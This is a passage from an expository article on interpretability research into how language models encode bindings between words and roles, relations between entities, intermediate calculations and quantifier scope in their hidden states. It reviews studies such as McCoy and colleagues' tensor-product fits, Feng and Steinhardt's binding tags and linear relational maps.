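2. Train the word vectors, the role vectors, M and b so that the formula comes as close as possible to the network's own hidden state.
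3. Replace the network's state with the calculated one and let the rest of the network run.
4. Count how often the output is still correct.

The first experiment used ten copies of a small network that reverses lists of letters. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends, the calculated states gave the right output at least 99.98% of the time in every copy. When all letters had the same role, which amounts to an unordered list of letters, the method did poorly. The unordered list worked reasonably well for networks that had learned to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order is irrelevant. These networks seem to rely on order mainly when their task requires it.

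McCoy and colleagues first studied large language models' hidden state at the full stop, the earliest position at which a model can have read the whole sentence. They used Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. For each model, they trained a separate decoder network to write out the sentence from that state alone. On sentences like "The spy helped the poet", built from 80 occupations and 16 verbs, the decoders made no mistakes at any layer they tested. They also made none on states calculated with the roles of subject, verb and object.

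For sentences with several clauses, however, roles based on a word's position from both ends of the sentence fitted the representation at the full stop much better than grammatical roles did, even when the decoder had to write out the grammatical structure. That representation therefore seems to encode mainly word order, from which the decoder can work out the grammar.

A decoder trained by researchers can't show how the language model uses its own states. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran a second set of tests, on GPT-OSS only, with six tasks in four domains: arithmetic, logic (syllogisms), code (predicting the output of a Python function) and language (turning sentences into the passive, the present tense or a question). In all 25 layers, they replaced every input token state that could vary between examples with a calculated one, then let GPT-OSS write the answer from the replacements.

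The best roles were specific to the task, such as "adjective modifying the object" or "second letter in the list x". Each token's state contained that token and every earlier one, with a role for each. GPT-OSS's own accuracy was 76% on syllogisms, 94% on the passive and above 96% on the rest. With the calculated states, the largest gap from these figures was 2.4%, in arithmetic.

### Moving "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer

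If a state is a sum of bound pairs, subtracting one pair and adding another should move a word to a different role. For the input "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", McCoy and colleagues subtract the vector for "clever" as the subject's adjective and add the vector for "clever" as the object's adjective. The network then behaves as if the input were "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

They tried 31 types of edit on GPT-OSS, with 100 examples of each, and the average success rate was 90.3%.

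| Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic expression | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective to the other noun | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause | 95.8% |

These edits might represent only a change in a word's position, not in its grammatical role. To check, McCoy and colleagues compared pairs of edits that make the same change in position but different changes in role. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", moving "popular" to "librarian" shifts it from fifth place to eighth, and from a phrase describing the subject to the object. In "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", the same move also shifts it from fifth place to eighth, but from the object to a phrase describing the object. If only word order mattered, each edit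 vector would work on both sentences.

An edit vector worked at least 94% of the time on the sentence type it was made for. On the other type, it worked at most 7% of the time for prepositional phrases and between 0% and 61% of the time for relative clauses. Grammar therefore matters for relative clauses too, but the separation is less clear.

In GPT-OSS, editing the hidden state at a word's own token was nearly enough to replace that word with another. Editing only that token worked much less well for changing the word's role, which required changing the later tokens too. A word's identity therefore sits mostly at one position, while its role is spread over several. This makes a lens that reads a single hidden state suited to finding a word's identity but poorly suited to finding its role.

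### Does a good fit show that the model uses the structure?

A close fit alone is weak evidence for tensor products. In the test with 80 occupations and 16 verbs, DISCOVER's word vectors and role vectors had 100 numbers each, enough for the method to learn an unrelated vector for every pair of word and role. Its perfect score is therefore compatible with both tensor products and the scheme they are supposed to replace.

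McCoy and colleagues confirmed the problem on a network they built to have no rule. Its encoder gave every pair its own random vector, and DISCOVER still fitted the network well. This objection applies less to the GPT-OSS fits, because the role vectors had 50 numbers while the tasks had between 185 and 3,771 roles.

The calculated state may also contain more information than the real one. The decoder correctly reproduced 71% of the sentences with several clauses from the real states in the middle layer of GPT-OSS, but 96% from the calculated ones. McCoy and colleagues infer that the real states are a noisy version of an exact structure. But DISCOVER starts from the correct words and positions, so it can restore information that the real state has lost. The decoder was trained only on real states, so they must contain the format to some degree. But the 96% doesn't measure how much of each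 sentence the model has kept.

In a stricter test, McCoy and colleagues fitted DISCOVER on examples in which, for instance, "scientist" was never the subject, then tested it on examples in which it was. If the vectors follow a rule, the vectors for "scientist" and for the subject role should be enough to predict the vector for the pair. If every pair has an unrelated vector, the best strategy is to assign the n words with new roles to the n open positions at random, which is right with probability 1/n!.

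On the network with random pair vectors, the method failed completely, as it should. On three of the large language models, it got 86–90% of examples right when each contained five unseen pairs, compared with 0.8% for random placement. On GPT-OSS with two unseen pairs, where random placement gets 50%, it got 94–100% on five of the six tasks but only 43% on the sixth, arithmetic. These figures come from the examples that the researchers used to tune the method, but the separate test examples led to the same conclusion, including the failure on arithmetic.

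The result depends on a penalty that pushes DISCOVER to use as few dimensions as possible. Without it, accuracy on the three language models was 0%. The penalty only stops the method from memorising pairs. The method's failure on random vectors shows that the penalty can't create a rule in the states of a network that has none.

The language models themselves had presumably met "scientist" as a subject many times, so the test shows that their vectors for familiar pairs are regular, but not that the models could handle a new pair. McCoy and colleagues point out that neural networks often fail on new pairs. For example, networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often made errors when it appeared as an object. Training could make the vectors for familiar pairs follow a regular pattern that the vectors for unfamiliar pairs don't follow.

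The best evidence that GPT-OSS uses the structure comes from the edits combined with the unseen pairs. Moving "clever" by subtracting and adding vectors would work even if every pair had its own unrelated vector, so the edits alone don't show that the vectors are regular. The unseen pairs alone don't show that the model uses this regularity, since regular vectors could exist without affecting the answer. A patching experiment by Zhang and McCoy has a similar limitation. They calculated the change in a hidden state when "linguist" replaces "actor" as the subject, and patches with the calculated change had almost exactly the same effects as ordinary patches (correlations above 0.999 in three models). But only the subject changed, so a separate vector for each occupation as subject would explain the result equally well.

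Even together, the results don't identify tensor products as the model's exact method. Several other proposals for binding vectors are special cases of the fitted formula, so DISCOVER would succeed on any of them. McCoy and colleagues claim only the broader structure, a sum of products of words and roles. They had to specify the roles by hand, on sentences from fixed templates, and they leave open how a model computes such states.

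### Tags that link two tokens

Binding can use addition as well as multiplication. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found an additive mechanism in the Pythia and LLaMA models. They gave the models short texts saying that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked where one of them lived. In their account, the model adds one tag, or binding identifier, to the states at "Alice" and "France", and a different one to the states at "Bob" and "Thailand". To answer a question about Bob, it retrieves the country whose tag matches Bob's.

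Because the tag doesn't depend on the names, Feng and Steinhardt could estimate the difference between two tags by averaging over many texts, which cancelled out the contributions of the people and countries. They used this difference to swap the tags in LLaMA-30b and measured how often the model still gave the original answer.

| Tags exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
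|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| On the countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| On the people | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| On both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Exchanging the tags on one side breaks the original pairing, and exchanging them on both sides restores it. General damage to the states is an unlikely explanation, because a second round of damage wouldn't repair the first. Adding random vectors instead left accuracy at 0.97 or higher.

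Addition works here because each person and each country has its own token. The state at "France" contains France and only one tag, so that tag must belong to France. If a single state contained France, Thailand and both tags, swapping the tags would leave the sum unchanged. As with the cats and dogs, the sum would not show which belonged to which. A lens at the token "France" would list France but might not list the tag, which is an arbitrary marker with no reason to match a word.

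Later work looked at what the tags consist of. According to *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024), models store the order in which people and things appear in a text in a small subspace of the hidden state, and this subspace is crucial to binding. This fits Feng and Steinhardt's earlier finding that the pairings hardly changed when they changed the positions the model assigned to the stored states. The model seems to rely on an order number stored in the state, not on the state's position when the model looks it up.

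Even the older models do not always use tags. Feng and Steinhardt describe a question-answering task that the models solved by binding the two items directly instead.

### The current character and the previous one

Tags let a model go back to the token where a fact was stated. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) studied whether one hidden state can also hold facts about several characters at once. They gave Qwen3-32B lists of eight characters, each with a four-sentence description that implied one of 15 traits, such as "brave" or "organized". At every full stop, they used a probe to predict the traits of all the characters described so far.

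The probe consisted of several linear classifiers, which Bogdan and Lindsey call slots, and learned which one to use for which character. With one slot, its overall accuracy was 29.7%, compared with about 7% for guessing. Two slots raised it to 47.0% and four to 56.3%. One slot specialised in the character the text was currently describing, and another in the character just before. Traits of characters further back were harder to recover, except for those of the first character.

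The two main slots, for the current and previous character, read from almost unrelated directions in the hidden state (their weights had a correlation of 0.11). "The current character is brave" and "the previous character is brave" therefore have different directions. If a token readout returned "brave" at the end of Bob's description, a reader couldn't tell whether it referred to Bob or to Alice, the previous character.

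Bogdan and Lindsey then tested whether the model uses the copy of Alice's information at Bob's tokens. In short lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool.", they patched the states at either character's tokens.

| Question to the model | Patching Alice's own tokens | Patching the next character's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | Changes the answer | Changes the answer |
| Is anyone tall? | Changes the answer | Almost no effect |
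| What is the tall character's name? | Changes the answer | No effect |

The copy also helps the model compare adjacent characters. When Bogdan and Lindsey added the direction for "the previous character is uncool" to the tokens describing a cool character, the model became more likely to report a conflict between the two characters. But when asked directly about Alice, the model used her own tokens, although a probe could read the same trait from Bob's.

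This limit is easy to see when one token has to represent two complete statements. Bogdan and Lindsey used sentences like "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." and asked who prepares or consumes what. "Food" is both what Alice prepares and what Bob consumes, and the model has to keep those two facts separate.

Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance, and much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B, often failed. A model can reach 75% by storing one of the two statements correctly and guessing the other. Most models were nearly perfect when each statement had its own sentence. They also did much better on "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where each name comes after the food, so a model can store each statement at a different name. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then recent frontier models, succeeded most consistently.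 How they do it is unknown. They may store both statements at one token or spread them over neighbouring tokens.

A model can fail these tests even if its state at a full stop contains the whole sentence, because it may usually get the answer from other tokens. McCoy and colleagues recovered whole sentences from the state at a single full stop, including sentences with two subjects and two objects, but they used a separate decoder. In GPT-OSS, the identity of a word could mostly be changed at its own token. The tests by Bogdan and Lindsey also required an immediate answer. A model that reasons in writing can often restate the sentence as "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food.", which gives each statement its own tokens.

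## Can a relation between two words be read directly?

Tuomi contrasted "The capital of Japan" with "The currency of Japan" by subtracting their hidden states. At "Japan", the readout gave place words and money words. One token later, at "is", it gave the names of capitals and currencies. The results differ because the model uses a hidden state both to predict the next token and to supply information to attention at later positions. At "Japan", the model predicts "is" for both prompts, so subtraction leaves mainly the information for later positions. At "is", the predicted answers differ and dominate the list. "London" and "Paris" probably appear there beside "Tokyo" because both prompts are about Japan, so subtraction removes much of what is specifically Japanese and leaves a difference that favours capitals in general over currencies in general.

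The words at "Japan" are only weak evidence that the model has already applied a relation to the country. "Capital" and "currency" come two tokens earlier, and attention could carry their topic forward without connecting it to Japan. When Tuomi used France instead, the currency side gave nearly the same words, such as "denomination" and "devalue". If the state had already connected currency to the country, the words might include "yen" for Japan or "euro" for France, although a weak signal could fall below the visibility threshold.

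### A relation as a map

A relation such as "capital of" links each subject to a different answer, Japan to Tokyo and France to Paris. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) describes two older ways to model relations. One adds the same vector to every subject, as in "Athens minus Greece plus Poland". The other, which Paccanaro and Hinton introduced in the early 2000s, multiplies the subject's vector by a matrix specific to the relation. A matrix can treat different parts of the vector differently, so the relation becomes a map from one set of points to another rather than a single point.

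Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for such maps inside language models. For each relation, they approximated the model's own computation as

o ≈ β · W · s + b

Here, s is the hidden state at the subject's last token in a middle layer, and o is the final hidden state, from which the model predicts the answer. W is the Jacobian of o with respect to s, averaged over eight examples of the relation. The constant b is the average of o − W · s over the same examples. The factor β is greater than 1 because W underestimates how much the final state varies between subjects.

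They tested 47 relations, using only facts that the model got right. Their main measure, faithfulness, is how often the map and the full model choose the same first token for new subjects. In GPT-J, faithfulness was above 60% for almost half of the relations. Adding a fixed vector and applying the unembedding directly to s both did worse. For some relations, such as a company and its chief executive, the map often failed even though the full model answered correctly.

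Hernandez and colleagues also use the map in reverse to change the model's answers. To make the model answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet" for Miles Davis, they subtract Davis's final state from a guitarist's, multiply the difference by an approximate inverse of W, and add the result to Davis's hidden state. For many relations, such edits controlled the output.

This method resembles the Jacobian lens, which also multiplies a hidden state by an average Jacobian. The lens averages over all kinds of text and has no constant term, so it lists what a state makes the model likely to say in general. A relation's map comes from prompts about that relation, so it lists what the state makes the model likely to say in reply to a particular question.

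### Which part of the map holds the relation?

Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. A map that captured only its own relation should fail on those subjects. But the maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a personal characteristic were nearly interchangeable, with an accuracy of around 0.65 in any combination. Maps that return a country also worked on each other's subjects. Christ and colleagues conclude that a map extracts a broad property, such as country or gender, rather than a specific relation.

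This would explain why the maps compress so well. GPT-J's hidden states have 4,096 numbers, so 47 maps contain about 788 million. Christ and colleagues replaced them all with one shared structure of fewer than a million numbers, which was more accurate than maps computed from eight examples each. The shared structure could produce maps for unseen relations, but mostly for those close to relations it was trained on. Arithmetic was an exception. After training on relations such as "plus 6", it produced maps for unseen arithmetic relations with an average accuracy of 0.96.

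*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) looks further at what each part of a map contributes. The formula adds a term that depends on the subject, β · W · s, to a constant. An example with invented scores shows how the sum can pick the right answer when neither part does so alone.

| Token | Constant for "capital of" | Subject term for Japan | Sum |
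|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Paris | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Osaka | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| yen | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The constant raises the scores of all capitals, and the subject term raises the scores of everything Japanese. Replacing the constant with one that raises the scores of all currencies would make "yen" the top answer with the same subject term.

Rohweder and colleagues tested this on OLMo-3-7B with two pairs of relations that share their subjects. They kept each relation's constant and, in separate tests, replaced its subject term with one from the other relation in the pair or one from a lens they computed on the neutral prompt "X is known for", which mentions no relation. The table shows how many subjects received the correct answer.

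| Relation | Subjects | Own subject term | Paired relation's term | Neutral term | Constant alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Country's largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Athlete's position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| Athlete's sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

The answers mostly stayed the same when the subject term came from the other relation, so the constant seems to contain much of what distinguishes the two relations. The country test was fairly strict, because in all 22 countries the capital isn't the largest city. But the samples are small, and the original map got only 12 of the 22 right, although the model itself answered all 22 correctly. The neutral term was also a poor substitute for countries.

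If this account is right, when a relation's constant can't narrow down the answers, the map depends on what the model already associates with the subject. For example, no single constant can favour the right father for hundreds of different people. In OLMo-3-7B, the map for a country's capital agreed with the model 87.5% of the time, compared with 7.5% for a person's father. When Rohweder and colleagues let the model write freely about each subject, it mentioned a city's country 96% of the time and a person's father 11% of the time.

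Across 28 relations, the neutral lens predicted which maps would be faithful with a rank correlation of 0.74, without any information about the relation. In six other models, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69, and in Qwen3-8B the plain logit lens predicted better. The neutral lens underestimated how faithful the maps were for relations with few possible answers. For example, people aren't known for the gender of their name, but a map can still get the gender right by choosing between two options.

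All these scores count only the first token of an answer, which sometimes carries little information. When OLMo-3-7B was asked where a person studied, its first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, and a map that returns the same token gets full credit. The hidden state may also represent the wrong subject. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the lens's top token was "whistlebl", apparently because the model associates the surname with a law firm known for whistleblowing services.

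### Which relations have a linear form?

Grammatical relations are the easiest to read directly. *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces* (Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara, 2026) found nearly perfect linear encoding for inflection, such as singular to plural, and for derivation, such as verb to noun. Errors were much larger for word meanings and encyclopedic facts, especially where one word has several correct partners. These one-to-many relations are hard to fit because a linear map returns one output for each word.

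A failed linear map doesn't prove that a relation has no linear form, because the result depends on the method. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) replaced the Jacobian, which they call a crude approximation, with a trained probe. They found that how linear a relation is differs between models and layers, and changes when the question is rephrased. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports a linear link between a subject's hidden state and the output vector of the answer, where Hernandez and colleagues had found none. The paper attributes the difference partly to its use of more examples per relation.

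Relations can also produce directions that don't correspond to any single token. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied chains such as Japan, Eastern Asia, Asia. They fitted a separate map for each step and inverted it to get one direction per parent, such as "part of France". In Llama-3.1-8B, these directions identified the right parent with accuracy ranging from 52% for research topics to 93% for organisations. To change a prediction, the researchers subtracted the true parent's direction from a child's hidden state and added another parent's direction. The new parent became more likely than the original in 35–67% of cases, depending on the domain. For example, the edit made the model place the Indian city of Silvassa in Japan, but it failed to make the model classify LeBron James as a tennis player.

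### Two colours that match

The relations discussed so far are facts that a model learns in training. Other relations exist only in the prompt, like the link between a person and a colour in "Lina is red, Niko is blue". Shu (2026), in *Shared Relations, Specific Choices*, studied whether a model's internal states also contain a relation between the two facts, namely whether the colours match.

There are two ways to read this from a vector. A direct decoder is a linear classifier that goes straight to "same" or "different". A two-step decoder uses separate classifiers for the two colours, after which the researcher compares the results. The two-step method needs only the colours, while the direct method needs the relation itself to be present. To see why, let a and b be +1 or −1 depending on each person's colour, and suppose that the vector were just a sum of separate contributions:

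h = μ + a · A + b · B

Any linear score of this vector has the form c + a·α + b·β. The scores of the two matching cases, (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2c, and so do the scores of the two mismatching cases. The classifier therefore can't put both matching cases above a threshold and both mismatching cases below it, so it gets at most three of the four right, or 75%. It can do better only if the vector has a further term, a · b · I, whose sign depends only on whether the colours match.

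Shu compared the decoders on 512 groups of matched prompts in the middle of GPT-2 Small.

| What the decoder read | Direct | Two-step |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden receivers | 84.62% | 78.61% |
| Source spans | 87.06% | 100% |
| Source spans after the chosen position | 68.21% | 80.81% |

A hidden receiver is the output of attention at one position, before the model adds it to the hidden state. Direct decoding did better on this output and exceeded the 75% limit, so the output must contain a term for the match. Errors also accumulate in the two-step method. If they were independent, 78.61% would correspond to about 88% accuracy on each colour.

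Source spans are estimates of the model's input, not states of the model. Shu starts from an attention output and works backwards through the earlier layers to estimate the input that would go with it, using the model's local derivatives on that prompt and statistics from ordinary text. Because the derivatives come from the whole prompt, the estimate even covers tokens that the attention output could not have drawn on. An estimate of the input would naturally keep the two colours separate, so it is unsurprising that reading each colour and comparing them works better. The reversal is therefore evidence about the reconstruction more than about where the model keeps the relation.

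The term for the match grows with depth. In the vectors Shu compared, it accounted for 9% of the variation due to the colours in an early layer of GPT-2 Small and 49% in a middle layer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, its share rose from 22% to 82%. The term is mostly the same whichever person the question is about. A single direction fitted on some names captured 80–89% of the term's energy for new names in the three models.

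However, this direction does not mark sameness in general, and may largely detect repeated words. When Shu used different words for the same category, it separated matches from mismatches only 50% of the time in GPT-2 Small (chance) and 64% in Llama-3.2-1B. Its effect on the answer also varies. In Qwen2.5, adding the same vector made the model slightly more likely to choose the correct person's colour on one set of prompts and less likely on another, though both effects were only a few thousandths of a logit (the score before softmax). The same relation can therefore be readable in two prompts but shift the answer in opposite directions.

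### From January and March to July

A relation can also be an intermediate step in a calculation. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models a message saying that a conference takes place between January 13 and March 13, the same length of time as between May 13 and a date the model has to complete. The answer, July, depends on the gap between the first two months, which the text never states.

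Call the three months A, B and C. Arora and colleagues ran every combination, 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728 prompts, and split the hidden state at the last token into parts:

h(A, B, C) = mean + h(A) + h(B) + h(C) + h(AB) + h(BC) + h(CA) + h(ABC)

The part h(A) is the average state over all prompts with the same first month, minus the overall mean. h(AB) is the average over all prompts with the same first two months, minus the overall mean, h(A), and h(B). It contains only what depends on the two months jointly. The last part, h(ABC), is what remains.

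The gap between two months A and B can appear only in a joint part. If a sum f(A) + g(B) depended only on the gap, averaging it over all values of B would give the same result for every A, because each A occurs with every gap exactly once. So f would be constant and, by the same argument, so would g. This is a version of the point about Lina and Niko, and of the point about products that bind words to roles.

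Llama-3.1-8B had the right month among its three most likely next tokens 85% of the time, and each joint part in the model followed its own pattern. Arora and colleagues then removed one part at a time from the last token's state and let the model continue.

| Part | What it mainly reflects | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| h(AB) | gap from first to second month | accuracy falls most around layers 15–17 |
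| h(BC) | gap from second to third month | little at any layer |
| h(CA) | gap from third to first month | little at any layer |
| h(ABC) | the answer, from about layer 18 | accuracy falls sharply from about layer 18 |

The model first combines two months into a gap, then combines the gap with the third month. Removing h(AB) at layer 15 also prevented the answer part from forming later, which supports this order. Keeping only the mean and h(AB) preserved accuracy in the middle layers. From layer 18 on, keeping only the mean and h(ABC) made the model more accurate than with no intervention, so some of the removed content was probably reducing accuracy.

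A clear geometric pattern in a model's representations does not mean that the model uses it. The parts h(BC) and h(CA) are both strongly organised by the gap between their months, but the prediction hardly depends on them. Pairs of months also produced these patterns in control prompts without the task, so the patterns may arise merely because two months appear in the same text. The part that reflects the answer formed only when the task was present. A probe for the gap between March and May would probably succeed on this model, but it would not show how the model reaches July.

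Removing a part only shows that the model needs something in it. To test whether the model uses the gap itself, Arora and colleagues averaged h(AB) over all pairs of months with the same gap. They then subtracted the average for the actual gap from the hidden state and added the average for a gap four months longer. In layers 14 to 17, this made the month four places later more likely. Using vectors from prompts about hours in prompts about months recovered much of the accuracy lost by removing h(AB), so the representation of a gap is partly independent of whether it is between hours or months.

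The same sequence appeared with weekdays and musical notes and in models from the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. But the method suits only relations with a definite arithmetic answer, and the number of prompts grows exponentially with the number of words involved. The method also doesn't produce words, and it finds the gap because the researchers already knew what to look for.

### Tokens that name a calculation

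Sometimes a token readout shows what the model is computing. Researchers fitted a Jacobian lens to Qwen3.6-27B and asked the model for the least common multiple of two numbers. On every such question they tried, "gcd" (greatest common divisor) appeared in the lens readout at the middle layers. This fits a standard method, which multiplies the two numbers and divides by their greatest common divisor. For 27 and 90, the divisor is 9 and the answer is 2,430 / 9 = 270.

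The lens's vector for "gcd" had no causal effect on the answer, so the researchers built other vectors from the data. For each greatest common divisor, they averaged the last token's hidden state over 20 prompts that shared it, then subtracted the average over all the divisors. When they replaced the vector for 9 with the one for 3 on the question about 27 and 90, the model answered 810.

The wrong answer, 810, equals 2,430 / 3, which suggests that the model divides by the divisor. A model could also find the least common multiple by writing 27 as 9 × 3 and 90 as 9 × 10, then multiplying 9 × 3 × 10, but changing the 9 to a 3 in that calculation would give 90. The model may use other methods as well.

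The "gcd" vector could have failed even if the lens got the direction right, because "gcd" names a kind of quantity, while the averaged vectors carry its value. Making a state more or less like "gcd" wouldn't turn a 9 into a 3. Swapping the lens's vector for "9" with its vector for "3" would be a closer comparison, but similar swaps between number words failed in Claude, so this might fail too. The researchers still learned from the token which variable to look for.

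Other tokens in the same model also affected its output. On ambiguous text, the lens listed Chinese tokens that mean "what does this mean". The model normally recognised the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", but after the researchers pushed its hidden states away from these tokens, it listed the health benefits of eggs. Random vectors had little or no effect. Another Chinese token, meaning "most likely", appeared before the model hedged. Asked where John went when he ran out of pencils, the model usually offered several possibilities, but with that token suppressed it answered that he went to the stationery store.

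These effects needed a strong push. Removing the state's component along the "what does this mean" directions generally changed nothing, which suggests that the lens's directions only roughly match the model's own. The random vectors partly control for the risk that strong pushes work through routes the model doesn't normally use.

An automated search over many kinds of text turned up few other convincing examples. The researchers suspect that the vocabulary limits what the lens can find, since it can show a calculation only if a single token names it. Chinese tokens probably appear so often because one token can express what takes a phrase in English.

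## Can quantifier scope be found in a model's hidden states?

"Every student read a book" has two meanings. Each student may have read some book, possibly a different one, or there may be one book that all of them read. "Every" and "a" are quantifiers, words that indicate how many things a statement covers, and the two meanings differ in which quantifier governs the other. Linguists call this relation quantifier scope and say that the governing quantifier takes wide scope. A reading has surface scope if the first quantifier in the sentence takes wide scope, and inverse scope if the second does.

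The difference is explicit in logical notation, where ∀x means "for every x", ∃y means "there is a y", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then".

surface scope: ∀x (student(x) → ∃y (book(y) ∧ read(x, y)))

inverse scope: ∃y (book(y) ∧ ∀x (student(x) → read(x, y)))

Both formulas contain the same parts, but ∀ comes first in one and ∃ in the other. Suppose there are three students and three books.

| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 |
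|---|---|---|
| Ana read | *Emma* | *Emma* |
| Ben read | *Dracula* | *Emma* |
| Cleo read | *Ulysses* | *Emma* |
| Surface scope (each student read some book) | true | true |
| Inverse scope (one book that all of them read) | false | true |

The inverse reading entails the surface reading, because if all the students read *Emma*, then each of them read a book. The reverse doesn't hold. Three students and three books make nine pairs, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible situations. The surface reading is true in 343 of them, and the inverse reading is true in 169 of those. The two readings differ only in the remaining 174 of the 343. If someone calls the sentence true in situation 2, that doesn't show which reading they had in mind.

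### Why a list of words doesn't separate the readings

"Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" differ in word order, but the two readings of "Every student read a book" have the same words in the same order, and the students are the ones who read in both. A tensor product of words and grammatical roles would therefore be the same for both readings, unless one of the roles were something like "takes wide scope".

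Wijnholds (2018), in *A Proof-Theoretic Approach to Scope Ambiguity in Compositional Vector Space Models*, locates the difference in how a reader derives the sentence's meaning, not in the meanings of its words. The paper also explains why scope is awkward for simple vector models. "All men sleep" is true if the set of men, A, is the same as the overlap between A and the set of sleepers, B:

A = A ∩ B

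The calculation uses A twice, but a model that combines word vectors only by linear maps uses each vector once. Transformers don't have this restriction, because several later positions can read the same hidden state and the MLPs are nonlinear. The argument therefore explains why word vectors alone can't determine scope, but it doesn't show that language models fail to represent scope.

Scope readings also have no everyday one-word names. "Surface" and "inverse" are linguists' terms, and ordinary English uses phrases such as "the same book" or "a book each". A readout might list "same" or "each", but a reader couldn't tell what was the same or whether the word came from elsewhere in the text.

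A separate vector for every reading, like the templates for long words, wouldn't be practical either. A sentence with n quantifiers has up to n! orders, so four quantifiers allow up to 24. Some orders mean the same thing, as in "A student saw a dog", and grammar rules out others. Even so, *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023) cites a count in which 5% of the sentences in one collection had at least 650,000 possible analyses once all the scope readings were included.

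Since no single token names a scope reading, one option is to let the model continue the text. "Every student read a book. It was" suggests one book, and "They were" suggests several. But the number of books does not always identify the reading. If each student happened to choose *Emma*, there is only one book even though the surface reading is the intended one. "They" could also refer to the students, and "It was" could begin "It was a quiet afternoon". The two follow-ups also end in different tokens, which makes them a poor pair for a contrastive readout.

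### Which reading do models prefer?

Most of the evidence on scope comes from models' behaviour. Fang, Li and Cong (2025), in *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs*, wrote 30 sentences like "Every child climbed a tree" and 30 like "A child climbed every tree", in both English and Chinese. Each sentence came with two short stories, one for each reading. They measured the sentence's surprisal after each story in seven models, from DistilGPT2, with 82 million parameters, to two versions of LLaMA with 7 billion. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability a model assigns to a text, so lower surprisal means the model assigned the sentence a higher probability.

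They report that most models preferred surface scope for "Every child climbed a tree", as people do, but inverse scope for "A child climbed every tree", where people prefer surface scope even more strongly. The pattern is simpler when the English results are grouped by what happens in the story. The table lists the four models with statistically significant preferences for both types of sentence.

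| Model | "Every child climbed a tree": different trees | Same tree | "A child climbed every tree": different children | One child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| GPT-2, English | 3.4 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| LLaMA, English | 3.1 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| LLaMA, Chinese | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.3 |

In every row, the sentence was more likely after the story in which different children climbed different trees. That story matches the surface-scope reading of the first sentence and the inverse-scope reading of the second, but "every" takes wide scope in both. The models may be biased toward wide scope for "every", or these stories may simply be a better lead-in to either sentence. Surprisal can't distinguish these explanations.

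The design makes the second explanation hard to rule out. The sample story for the surface reading of "Every child climbed a tree" contains that exact sentence, which would make it easier to predict however the model handles scope. The inverse reading entails the surface reading, so if all the children in the other story climbed the same tree, the sentence is true on both readings, and accepting it there doesn't show that a model has the inverse one. Fang and colleagues advise caution about this type of sentence for that reason. "A child climbed every tree" is a better test, because only its inverse reading is true if different children climbed the trees. But a true sentence can still be an unlikely continuation, and surprisal measures only how unlikely it is.

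The comparison between languages has a similar weakness. According to the prevailing theory, Chinese allows only surface scope in such sentences, though some experiments suggest otherwise. Fang and colleagues compared the surprisal of the inverse reading in the two languages and found it less likely in Chinese mainly in the BERT models. However, the English GPT-2 gave the Chinese sentences a lower surprisal (about 2) than the English ones (3.4 to 4.6), probably because its tokenizer splits Chinese characters into pieces and the later pieces are easy to guess. It would be fairer to compare the gap between the two readings within each language.

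Fang and colleagues also scored how similar the models' responses were to ratings from native speakers and language learners. Most similarity scores were above 0.7, even though several models had the opposite preference to people on "A child climbed every tree". A high score therefore doesn't show that a model interprets scope as people do.

They then asked a newer model, DeepSeek-R1, to state the probability of each sentence as a number. It favoured the surface reading in 96.7% of the Chinese cases and just over 73% of the English ones, which fits the theory better than the results from most of the smaller models. However, the probability a model states may not match the one it actually assigns. In a later version of the study, *Semantic Capacity in Language Learners and LLMs* (2026), Fang, Li and Cong report that giving models the persona of a monolingual or bilingual speaker also affected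 their behaviour.

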